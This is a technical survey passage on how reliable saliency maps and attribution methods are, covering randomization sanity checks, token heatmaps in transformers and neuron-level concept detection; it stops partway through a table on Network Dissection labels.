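The finding that guided backpropagation maps did not change at all was partly due to a software error. *When Explanations Lie* (2019), by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that left the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the randomization reached the early layers. This presumably puts the X-ray comparison in doubt too, because that comparison used a completely random network.

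There was already evidence that the early layers matter. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had randomized one layer at a time in a trained VGG-16 network. With a random first layer, the guided backpropagation map became blurry. With a random layer in the third of the five convolutional blocks, the map was sharp but included much of the background, and with one in the fifth block it was sharp and free of background. Randomizing only the dense layers, which combine the convolutional features into class scores, barely altered the map.

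*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a follow-up led by Adebayo, makes the corrected, narrower claim that guided backpropagation and several related methods are invariant to the weights of the higher layers of VGG-16. This is still a serious defect in an explanation of a classification, because the higher layers determine which class the network chooses. The same study showed people the outputs and maps of a model with a random top layer. They firmly rejected the model, mainly because its labels were wrong and rarely because of its maps.

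### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie and colleagues explain the failure with a network that has random weights, one layer of filters, a ReLU and a final weighted sum. Consider one small patch $y$ of the picture. Let $w_i$ be filter $i$, and $v_i$ the weight that connects its output at this patch to the class score. Apart from a scaling factor, the backward pass gives this patch the map

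$$s(y) = \sum_i h(v_i)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

The last factor keeps only the filters that are active on the patch. The function $h$ is $h(v) = v$ for the plain gradient and $h(v) = \max(v, 0)$ for guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals.

An active random filter points in a random direction, except that its product with $y$ must be positive. When many active filters are averaged, their components at right angles to $y$ cancel, leaving a vector that points along $y$. Guided backpropagation computes such an average because its weights $h(v_i)$ are never negative. Its map of each patch therefore approximates the patch itself, and together the maps reproduce the picture, whichever class the researcher asks about. In the plain gradient, the weights $v_i$ are negative as often as positive, so the components along $y$ also cancel and only noise remains.

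The approximation improves with the number of filters, and fewer are needed when the filters are small because there are fewer directions to average out. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand would bring the error below 0.1. In a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient produced noise. Guided backpropagation also produced noise in a fully connected network, where every hidden unit receives the whole picture. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller picture, the fully connected network did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters.

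Training changes which patches appear in the map. The first filters of a trained network respond to edges, so patches without edges activate few of them and disappear from the map, and later convolutional layers remove more. This produces the clean maps that made the method popular. But in VGG-16, the weights entering any two neurons of the first dense layer had very similar distributions, and Nie and colleagues argue that each neuron therefore sends back nearly the same signal, whichever class the map is for. They also altered a picture of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

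*When Explanations Lie* adds a reason that depth makes the problem worse. A backward pass multiplies a signal by one matrix after another. Some methods, including certain versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, use matrices without negative entries, and long products of such matrices tend towards rank 1. A matrix of rank 1 turns every incoming signal into a multiple of one fixed vector. Take

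$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and two signals, (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another. After one multiplication they are (2, 1) and (1, 2). After two they are (5, 4) and (4, 5), and after three (14, 13) and (13, 14). The signals began at right angles and are now almost parallel. Whatever the layers above do, they can soon change only the overall brightness of the map, and scaling the map for display removes that. A matrix with a negative entry need not have this effect. For example,

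$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

rotates both signals by the same angle, so they stay at right angles through any number of layers.

Guided backpropagation keeps the negative weights, so the argument does not apply to it in this form. But it sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU, so signals for different classes cannot point in opposite directions there, and in practice they also converge. Sixt and colleagues examined eight methods that modify the backward pass, using VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and found that only DeepLIFT's maps depended on the later layers' weights.

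### How the input leaves its shape on the map

Gradient times input can keep its shape for a simpler reason, which a linear model shows. Let $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with input $x = (10,\ 0.1)$. Suppose training produced the weights (0.5, 2) and the other two rows are random replacements.

| Weights | Gradient | Gradient × input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (5, 0.2) | 5.2 |
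| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (10, −0.1) | 9.9 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−10, 0.1) | −9.9 |

The gradient is the weights, so it changes completely. Gradient times input gives $x_1$ a far larger score than $x_2$ in all three rows because the inputs differ by a factor of 100. In a linear model, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same scores as gradient times input. The effect is extreme in MNIST images, where the background is exactly zero and scores zero under any weights, so a digit remains visible in the map of any network.

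But each of these maps correctly divides the output among the inputs. With the weights (1, −1), $x_1$ contributes 10 to an output of 9.9. The maps look alike because all three functions depend mainly on $x_1$ at this input, despite their different weights. So similar maps do not prove that the method ignores the weights.

The last two rows differ only in their signs, so a map of absolute values would look the same for both. Random weights flip signs about half the time. This explains why the signed rank correlation fell to zero in the experiments while the unsigned correlation stayed high.

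The dispute over signs began before the full paper appeared. A workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), first reported that random and trained networks have similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that their method does respond to randomization if one keeps the signs. Under each map they also printed the sum of its scores, which approximates the logit's rise from the baseline and is lost when the maps are scaled.

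*Sanity Checks* includes both versions of the rank correlation and concedes that scaling hides the sum, but contends that these properties do not affect how people perceive a map. The two sides largely agree on the facts. Integrated gradients passes the weight test when its output is treated as a list of signed numbers, but a picture in which brightness shows the absolute score can look convincing even for a network that has learned nothing.

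### Noise and the layers that stay intact

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. They begin with SSIM, which for each pair of patches includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If the maps are independent noise, the expected covariance is zero and the similarity is close to its minimum, which counts as the best possible result. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would do superbly. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise, so the plain gradient may owe some of its good score to being noisy.

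Their second objection concerns randomizing from the top. Halfway through the procedure, the network is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the random upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of grass, neither does the whole network, before or after the upper layers are randomized. A faithful map should give the grass a score near zero both times, so the two maps should resemble each other to some extent.

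Parts of the picture that strongly activate $\phi$ also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron with random weights that takes input from two groups of activations, where those in one group are at least $K$ times as large as those in the other. They give a formula for the probability that the smaller activations contribute more to the neuron than the larger ones, given that the larger ones contribute positively. If both groups have the same number of activations and $K = 10$, the formula gives about 3 per cent.

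Randomizing one layer hardly changes what some networks compute. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unaltered. After Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. Because the network was still computing much the same thing, a heatmap that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

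These arguments weaken as the randomization moves down, because less of $\phi$ remains. They also do not answer the objection that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class. Still, Binder and colleagues found that it outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a different kind of test, which blurs the highest-scoring patches and measures how far the prediction falls. It was evidently good at finding patches that affected the prediction. However, as with the pixel-deletion tests of Srinivas and Fleuret, a map could do well on this test just by tracing the main object.

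Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanation. They would use the test only to establish whether randomization has an effect, not to compare two methods that both pass. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes to the test. The first reduces noise by averaging each map over several perturbed copies of the input before comparing maps. The second compares the map's entropy, a measure of its complexity, before and after randomizing the whole network, instead of measuring how similar the two maps are.

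### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the pictures used in the original test made it misleading. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the digit because nothing else is there, its map will highlight the digit, and so will a correct map of the trained network. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of the problem because many contain one centred object.

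In causal terms, the task is a confounder. It determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researcher uses to test the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore measure the effect of training on the map of a picture $x$ as an average over tasks $t$ from which the picture could have come:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The original test is the special case with only the usual task for each dataset.

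They then designed tasks in which a correct map could not highlight everything in the picture. In one, half of the MNIST digits were missing their lower half, and the network had to detect this. The guided backpropagation maps of the trained network now differed clearly from those of a random one. In another, a rectangle or circle could appear beside the digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape, each with 99 per cent accuracy, and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for each.

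For the third task they joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon. Each pair had one picture from each of two groups of classes. The label always came from the first group, so the network could ignore the other picture. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on this task to about 77 per cent accuracy. In their example, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but it highlighted both pictures for the pretrained network before fine-tuning and for a network with random weights.

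Yona and Greenfeld give no similarity scores, but their example maps are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The maps are also compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, because fine-tuning could teach the convolutional layers to let espresso patches through and filter out baboons. That would change the map even if the layers above had no effect on it. These tasks compare differently trained networks, so they do not test whether the map depends on the higher layers of one network.

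### What a pass or a failure establishes

A method that gives the same map whatever the weights are cannot explain what the weights do, and none of the critics disputes this. But similar maps are evidence of this defect only if a correct map would have changed and the similarity measure preserves the information that the method provides. Guided backpropagation fails this stricter test for the higher layers, since the experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 agree with the theory. The original claim that it is independent of all the weights does not hold. SSIM also does not justify rejecting integrated gradients or ranking the methods that pass.

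Another original conclusion still holds, that looking at a map is a poor way to judge whether it depends on the model. The critics' results reinforce this by showing that correct maps can also look alike. The lesson extends beyond heatmaps, and researchers later applied it to sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a model's activations, by training them on transformers with random weights.

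Passing the randomization tests establishes much less. Swapping the left and right halves of every plain gradient map would leave the maps exactly as sensitive to the weights, but they would attribute the output to the wrong pixels. Noise generated anew for each map also passes, even though it doesn't depend on the weights at all. Sensitivity to the weights is a necessary condition for H2, and the tests can at best confirm that one condition.

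### The weight test on a text classifier

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests on text in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They fine-tuned BERT, a transformer that reads all the tokens of a sentence together, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They then randomized its layers, starting from the top, with ten random trials per layer. They computed both the usual "global" version of integrated gradients and a "local" version that doesn't multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline.

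Both versions changed as soon as the first layer was randomized. For both, the median cosine similarity between the old and new maps was close to 0, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated maps. The main example was the sentence "it is such a fantastic movie", and a set of ten sentences gave similar results. Maps from a model trained on shuffled labels also looked quite different from the originals. But the multiplier mattered on images. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized an Inception network, the global maps retained the structure of the picture, and the local maps had an SSIM about half that of the global maps.

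They give two reasons for the difference. The entries of a token's embedding do not form a visible pattern as the pixels of a picture do, and the researcher adds up the entries' scores to get one score per token. If a token's embedding is (2, 1), the baseline is zero and the averaged gradient is (1, 1), the entries score 2 and 1, so the token scores 3. If randomization changes the averaged gradient to (−1, 1), the entries score −2 and 1. Their absolute values are unchanged, but the token's score becomes −1. With hundreds of entries, positive and negative scores largely cancel, and little of the input's pattern remains.

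Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. Part of that contrast comes from the choice of measure, because SSIM responds to visible structure, whereas cosine similarity accounts for the sign of every token's score. In an appendix, they report that rank correlations for the Inception maps fell close to zero after they randomized only the last layer, with or without the multiplier. For BERT, the median rank correlation was also close to zero, though the correlations varied more. By this measure, integrated gradients passes the randomization test on both kinds of data, and the main difference with images is how much of the original picture a viewer can still see in the map. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing every map with and without the multiplier, so users can tell how much of the pattern comes from the input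 alone.

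## Heatmaps over tokens in a transformer

The maps that Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested on BERT trace the output back to the input tokens. Maps that stop at a hidden layer also rely on premise H3, that a position in that layer still corresponds to the same position in the input. Convolution makes H3 roughly true, but attention does not guarantee it.

### Where a hidden position gets its information

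If a network's filters each read three neighbouring positions in a row of pixels, then after three layers each position depends on seven pixels, centred on its original location. From one end of the seven to the other, the pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to that position. If all the weights are similar in size, most of the influence comes from the three central pixels, which account for 19 of the 27 routes. Adding layers widens this window of pixels, eventually to the whole picture, but the window stays centred on the same place. A late position in an image network therefore corresponds to a blurred area around its original location, which is accurate enough for Grad-CAM to stretch its coarse grid over the picture.

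An attention layer has no such window. From the vector at each position it computes a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position $j$ and the key at position $i$, after a softmax over all $i$, gives the attention weight $p_{ij}$. The layer's output at position $j$ is then

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the value at position $i$. A distant position can have as large a weight as a neighbouring one, so a single layer can bring information from the first word of a text to the last. (In most models that generate text, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones.) The residual stream limits the mixing, because each position keeps its own vector and the layers only add to it. One has to measure how much of the original token remains.

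Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, did so for BERT, using 408 examples with an average length of 58 tokens. Let $e_j^l$ be the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$, and $x_i$ the input vector of token $i$. They defined the contribution of token $i$ to position $j$ as its share of the total gradient:

$$c_{ij}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

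The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth and last. The last figure is still about six times the 1.7 per cent that each token would contribute in an equal split among 58. But in the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own at 30 per cent of positions.

In a second experiment, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden vectors back to input vectors and looked up the nearest input token in the same example. This recovered the right token 93 per cent of the time even from the last layer. The two results are compatible, since picking one token out of a few dozen takes little information. A late-layer vector at the position of "movie" usually still identifies the word, but most of what influences the vector comes from elsewhere in the text.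 The shares are also limited because they come from plain gradients, which measure only sensitivity to small changes.

Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights can serve as explanations. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of attention weights will in general produce the same output.

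### Background patches that describe the whole picture

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them as tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that the vectors at some patch positions had lost much of their connection to the patch. In a 40-layer model from the DINOv2 family, about 2 per cent of the final patch vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers mostly lay in uniform background areas, where a patch resembles its neighbours and overwriting it loses little information. To find out what the vectors contained, the researchers trained linear models to predict various properties from a single patch vector.

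| Predicted from one patch vector | Accuracy, ordinary patches | Accuracy, outlier patches |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the picture | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The vector at a patch of empty sky can therefore encode the type of aircraft elsewhere in the picture. If a heatmap highlights that patch, the network may be using the vector at that position, but the sky itself is not the evidence, so H3 fails for these patches.

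The outliers appeared around layer 15, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. Darcet and colleagues suspected that the network needed somewhere to keep information about the whole picture. They retrained three kinds of vision transformer with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the picture, and the outliers disappeared. On one benchmark, the score of a method that finds objects from patch vectors rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP, another of the three.

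*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and shows that one can move the outliers to an extra token without retraining the model, with results comparable to trained registers. However, *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that a network with registers may draw its global information about the image from them instead of from the patches. A cleaner patch map could then still fail to show where that information came from.

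### Making the scores add up again

A map that carries its scores back to the input tokens does not need H3, but every layer along the way must pass on the correct total. Otherwise, the scores will not divide up the output as H1 requires. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that two parts of the transformer fail to pass on the correct total under gradient times input.

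One is layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations doubles both the numerator and the divisor, so the output stays the same. The sum of gradient times input is the rate at which the output changes as one scales all the inputs up together, so here it has to be close to zero. Write $R(x_i) = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ for the score of an input to the layer, $R(y_i)$ for the score of an output, and $\epsilon$ for the small constant that prevents division by zero. The result of Ali and colleagues is then

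$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \sum_i R(y_i)$$

For example, let the inputs be (4, 2, 0) and let $f$ be the first normalized entry. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.63, so $f$ is about 1.22.

| Method | Score of 4 | Score of 2 | Score of 0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with the divisor held constant | 1.63 | −0.41 | 0 | 1.22 |

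The other part is attention, which multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6, so the scores add up to 12 instead of 6. In an attention head, the discrepancy depends on how the query-key matches vary together with the tokens' vectors, and some heads get too much or too little of the total. In a transformer trained to classify digits, Ali and colleagues found that the sum of the scores was almost anticorrelated with the output.

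The repair by Ali and colleagues treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalization as constants while computing the explanation. Gradient times input then gives scores that add up to nearly the right total, and the small gaps probably come from constants added in the linear layers. To test the maps, Ali and colleagues replaced every token of a sentence with an "unknown" token, restored the originals from the highest score to the lowest, and tracked the probability of the correct class. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the area under this curve was 0.664 for a random order, 0.847 for gradient times input and 0.908 for the repaired version. Holding only the divisor constant gave 0.907 and holding only the attention weights constant gave 0.855, so nearly all of the improvement on SST-2 came from the change to layer normalization.

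Holding the attention weights constant has a cost, because the map then omits whatever a token does by directing attention. In the question "What colour was the second car?", the word "second" may matter mainly because it determines which part of a text the model draws on. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore let relevance flow through the weights as well. Their method holds fewer things constant. When attention multiplies a weight by a value, each factor receives half of the relevance. For the softmax, they approximate the function by a straight line at the actual input, which treats its slopes as constants. If $x_i$ is the softmax's $i$-th input, $s_i$ its $i$-th output and $R_i$ the relevance arriving at that output, the input receives

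$$x_i \Big( R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j \Big)$$

These scores do not have to add up to the relevance that arrived. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remainder to a constant term. They argue that part of a softmax's output does not come from its inputs, since a softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ for each.

Other parts of the network need rules too. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' approach had no rule for the activation functions in the MLP layers. The rule it describes passes relevance through these functions unchanged. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, found that existing methods also lost the relevance that belongs to token positions, because they ignored the signals that encode each token's position.

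Attribution scores can add up to a network's output and still depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the order in which the network multiplies its inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, AttnLRP's halving rule gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Both sets add up to 24, but because they differ, the rule lacks implementation invariance, a property that guided backpropagation also lacks.

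A study by You and colleagues compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure the drop in output when a single token is removed. On BERT classifiers of film reviews, the version with constant attention weights agreed better with leave-one-out, mostly because of the middle and late layers, but AttnLRP does better in tests that delete or insert many tokens in order of their scores. Neither test settles which map is right. In the product above, setting any one input to zero reduces the output from 24 to zero, so the leave-one-out scores add up to 72. A map that divides the output must add up to 24, so it cannot match them. For transformers, as for image networks, H1 holds only relative to a chosen rule for dividing the output.

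### A new target at every step

A classifier produces one output to explain, but a language model that writes a 200-token answer makes 200 predictions, each with its own heatmap. Every token it writes also becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Suppose a model works through an arithmetic problem, writes "so 12 apples are left" and ends with "The answer is 12". The heatmap for the final "12" may highlight mainly the earlier "12", which is correct but shows little about which parts of the question mattered.

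The usual procedure computes a map for each token of interest, discards the scores of generated tokens and adds up what remains for the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, keep the discarded scores and follow them back. Their method, CAGE, takes any attribution method, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the scores for each generated token so that they add up to 1. The result is a graph in which each token or sentence has weighted links to everything before it. If the matrix $A$ holds the direct shares, the total influence along all paths is

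$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one intermediate step and then an answer. The step gets 0.8 of its influence from sentence 1 and 0.2 from sentence 2. The answer gets 0.1 from sentence 1, 0.3 from sentence 2 and 0.6 from the step. The usual procedure counts only the direct influence of each sentence on the answer, 0.1 and 0.3, so sentence 2 appears three times as important. With the indirect paths included, sentence 1 has 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and sentence 2 has 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so sentence 1 is more important.

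Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual procedure on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, using five attribution methods. In one test, they inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems and measured coverage, the fraction of the original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE had higher coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. With a method that replaces one sentence at a time, CAGE raised coverage on Llama 3 8B from 0.262 to 0.437. With integrated gradients on Qwen 3 8B, coverage barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.580.

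They also removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on the arithmetic problems, with an average improvement of 16 per cent, and in all 40 that they ran with the two larger models on two other datasets. This is good evidence that indirect influence matters when a model reasons in steps. The coverage results are harder to interpret, because the measure assumes that every original sentence should count about equally. The best coverage was only 0.635. Dropping the negative scores also hides any sentence that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction of the model's computation, not a direct reading of it.

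### Tests of token heatmaps

Premise H2, that a map reflects what this trained model computes, is easiest to test when the right answer is known in advance. For text classifiers, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* proposed planting a word in the training texts that gives away the label, training a classifier that relies on it, and checking how highly each heatmap ranks that word. The study compared many configurations of the four most popular heatmap methods of 2021. Configurations that earlier work had judged inferior sometimes beat those it had judged superior, so good results in one setting are a poor guide to which map will find a shortcut in another. Planted words are also easier to find than most of the reasons behind a language model's output.

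When there is no planted answer to check a heatmap against, researchers usually remove tokens and see how the output changes. But the shortened text may be unlike anything in the training data. Keeping the top fifth of a review's words might leave "gorgeous seductive", and the output could change because the fragment is so unusual. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks have the same problem, because the output shows how the model extrapolates to strange input, not what the missing word did in the original.

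One way to test a heatmap is to remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores, so that the test uses the scores themselves and not just their ranking. Two existing measures keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise set it to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these measures favour maps with high average scores, because such maps keep more of the text. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept an expected 80 words, while integrated gradients kept only 18. The random map did better on sufficiency, which measures how well the kept words preserve the model's prediction, scoring 0.132 against 0.089.

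Huang and Chan corrected this by raising all the scores in a map to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every map keeps the same expected fraction $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Huang and Chan varied $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and compared eight methods with random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five datasets. All eight methods now beat random scores on average for sufficiency, and none was clearly best. The results were weaker for comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the high-scoring words changes the prediction. Random scores had a higher average comprehensiveness than three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. On SST-2, random scores ranked first for comprehensiveness on one model and second on the other. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average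 comprehensiveness on both models.

The methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context to do the task or the maps put the most important words in the wrong order. Their correction makes the comparison fairer but does not fully answer the objection about unfamiliar input, since a text with some embeddings set to zero is still unlike ordinary text.

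Another response is to damage the text in more than one way and compare each map with chance. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) keep the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and measure how much of the prediction remains. They do the same for 50 random sets of the same size and report the win rate, the percentage of random sets that the map beats. The random sets also leave fragments, so the comparison controls for the damage that any removal would do. They repeat the test with infill, which replaces the other tokens with words from other examples instead of deleting them. They apply both versions to attention and gradient maps for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets.

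With deletion, the win rate was below 50 per cent in 18 of 56 settings, 14 of which involved gradient maps. Basu and Chakraborty call these maps "anti-faithful", but nine of the 18 were within five points of 50, which is closer to chance than to a systematic error. In the clearer failures, the gradient map often gave its highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. The choice between deletion and infill could also reverse the verdict:

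| Model and task | Map | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, same task | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1, same task | Gradient | 97.2% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

In 5 of the 28 settings with attention maps, switching between the two versions moved the win rate across 55 per cent, the level that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence. They recommend trusting a map more when both versions agree. The maps for Qwen and Llama 3.1 in the table pass that test, so some heatmaps identify tokens that matter to current language models. But the results for one model or task do not carry over to another, and a map's appearance does not show whether it is accurate. For three of the models, the win rate had no detectable correlation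 with how well the highlighted words matched the words that people had marked as reasons (all correlations were below 0.04 in absolute value).

Random comparisons are equally useful for assessing written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty scored the reasoning steps of ten models in 120 settings, using both ICE and an older benchmark that has no random baseline. Their results on comprehensiveness differed in 44 per cent of cases, nearly always because the steps passed the older benchmark but not ICE. Removing the supposedly important steps had a large effect on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model classifying film reviews, with a score of 0.86, but the win rate against random steps was only 20 per cent.

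Madsen and colleagues answer the objection by changing the model. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to reconstruct texts in which a random fraction of the tokens, from none to all, has been replaced by a mask. A missing token is therefore a familiar input. The score of token $i$ for an output $y$ is the fall in that output's logit when the mask takes the token's place:

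$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Julius Adebayo, who led the randomization tests on image networks, is a co-author. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its design also includes a layer of named concepts, so the difference in scores does not measure the effect of masking alone.

Masking a token is a fair way to test the effect of removing it from this model, which was trained with masks, but not from the many models trained without them. Masking one token at a time also does not solve the saturation problem, since two words that are each enough for a prediction would both score zero.

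## Single neurons as concept detectors in image networks

Researchers tested the neuron assumption on image networks before applying it to language models. Premise N1 is that each neuron stands for one concept, and N2 is that the inputs that activate a neuron most reveal that concept. Researchers who study image networks usually call a neuron a unit, which in a convolutional layer means a whole filter.

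### Three ways to read a neuron

The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to look at the images that activate it most. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network trained only to classify scenes and reported that some of its units detected objects. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe the test. Raters looked at the 60 images that activated a unit most, and the unit counted as an object detector if more than 75 per cent of them showed the same thing, such as a lamp.

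Objects often appear together in photographs, so a neuron whose top photographs all show dogs on grass could be responding to either. Researchers can try to separate the two with feature visualization, which synthesizes an image to excite the neuron. Olah and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link, because everything in the resulting image is there to make the neuron fire more. But adjusting the pixels freely often produces noise that people cannot interpret, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images. Gale and colleagues, for example, used a second network that generates realistic pictures. Some of what a viewer recognises may therefore come from the constraint rather than the neuron.

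The third way is to compare where a neuron fires with labels people have drawn on the pictures. Nobody has to look at each neuron, so this method can cover a whole network.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed the third way in *Network Dissection*. They assembled a set of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5 per cent of positions across all the pictures. They then stretched the unit's activation grid to the size of each picture $x$ and marked the region $M_k(x)$ above that level. If $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the unit's score for the concept is

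$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

which is the area that the two regions share, divided by the area that they cover together. Each unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

That threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8 per cent of their area. But a unit that marks so few positions can cover only a small part of a common concept, so even a very selective unit may score low. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a VGG-16 network trained on scenes, using a similar score. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer scored only 0.09 for airplanes, yet a simple cut-off on its activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with 85.6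 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. The 512 units of that layer matched 93 different concepts, 51 of which were objects.

To check the labels from *Network Dissection*, human raters looked at the image patches that most strongly activated each unit in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to classify scenes. A unit counted as interpretable if the raters agreed that a description written by another person fit its patches. For these units, the raters then judged whether the automatic label fit the patches too.

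| Layer | Units | Interpretable units | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 37% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 56% |
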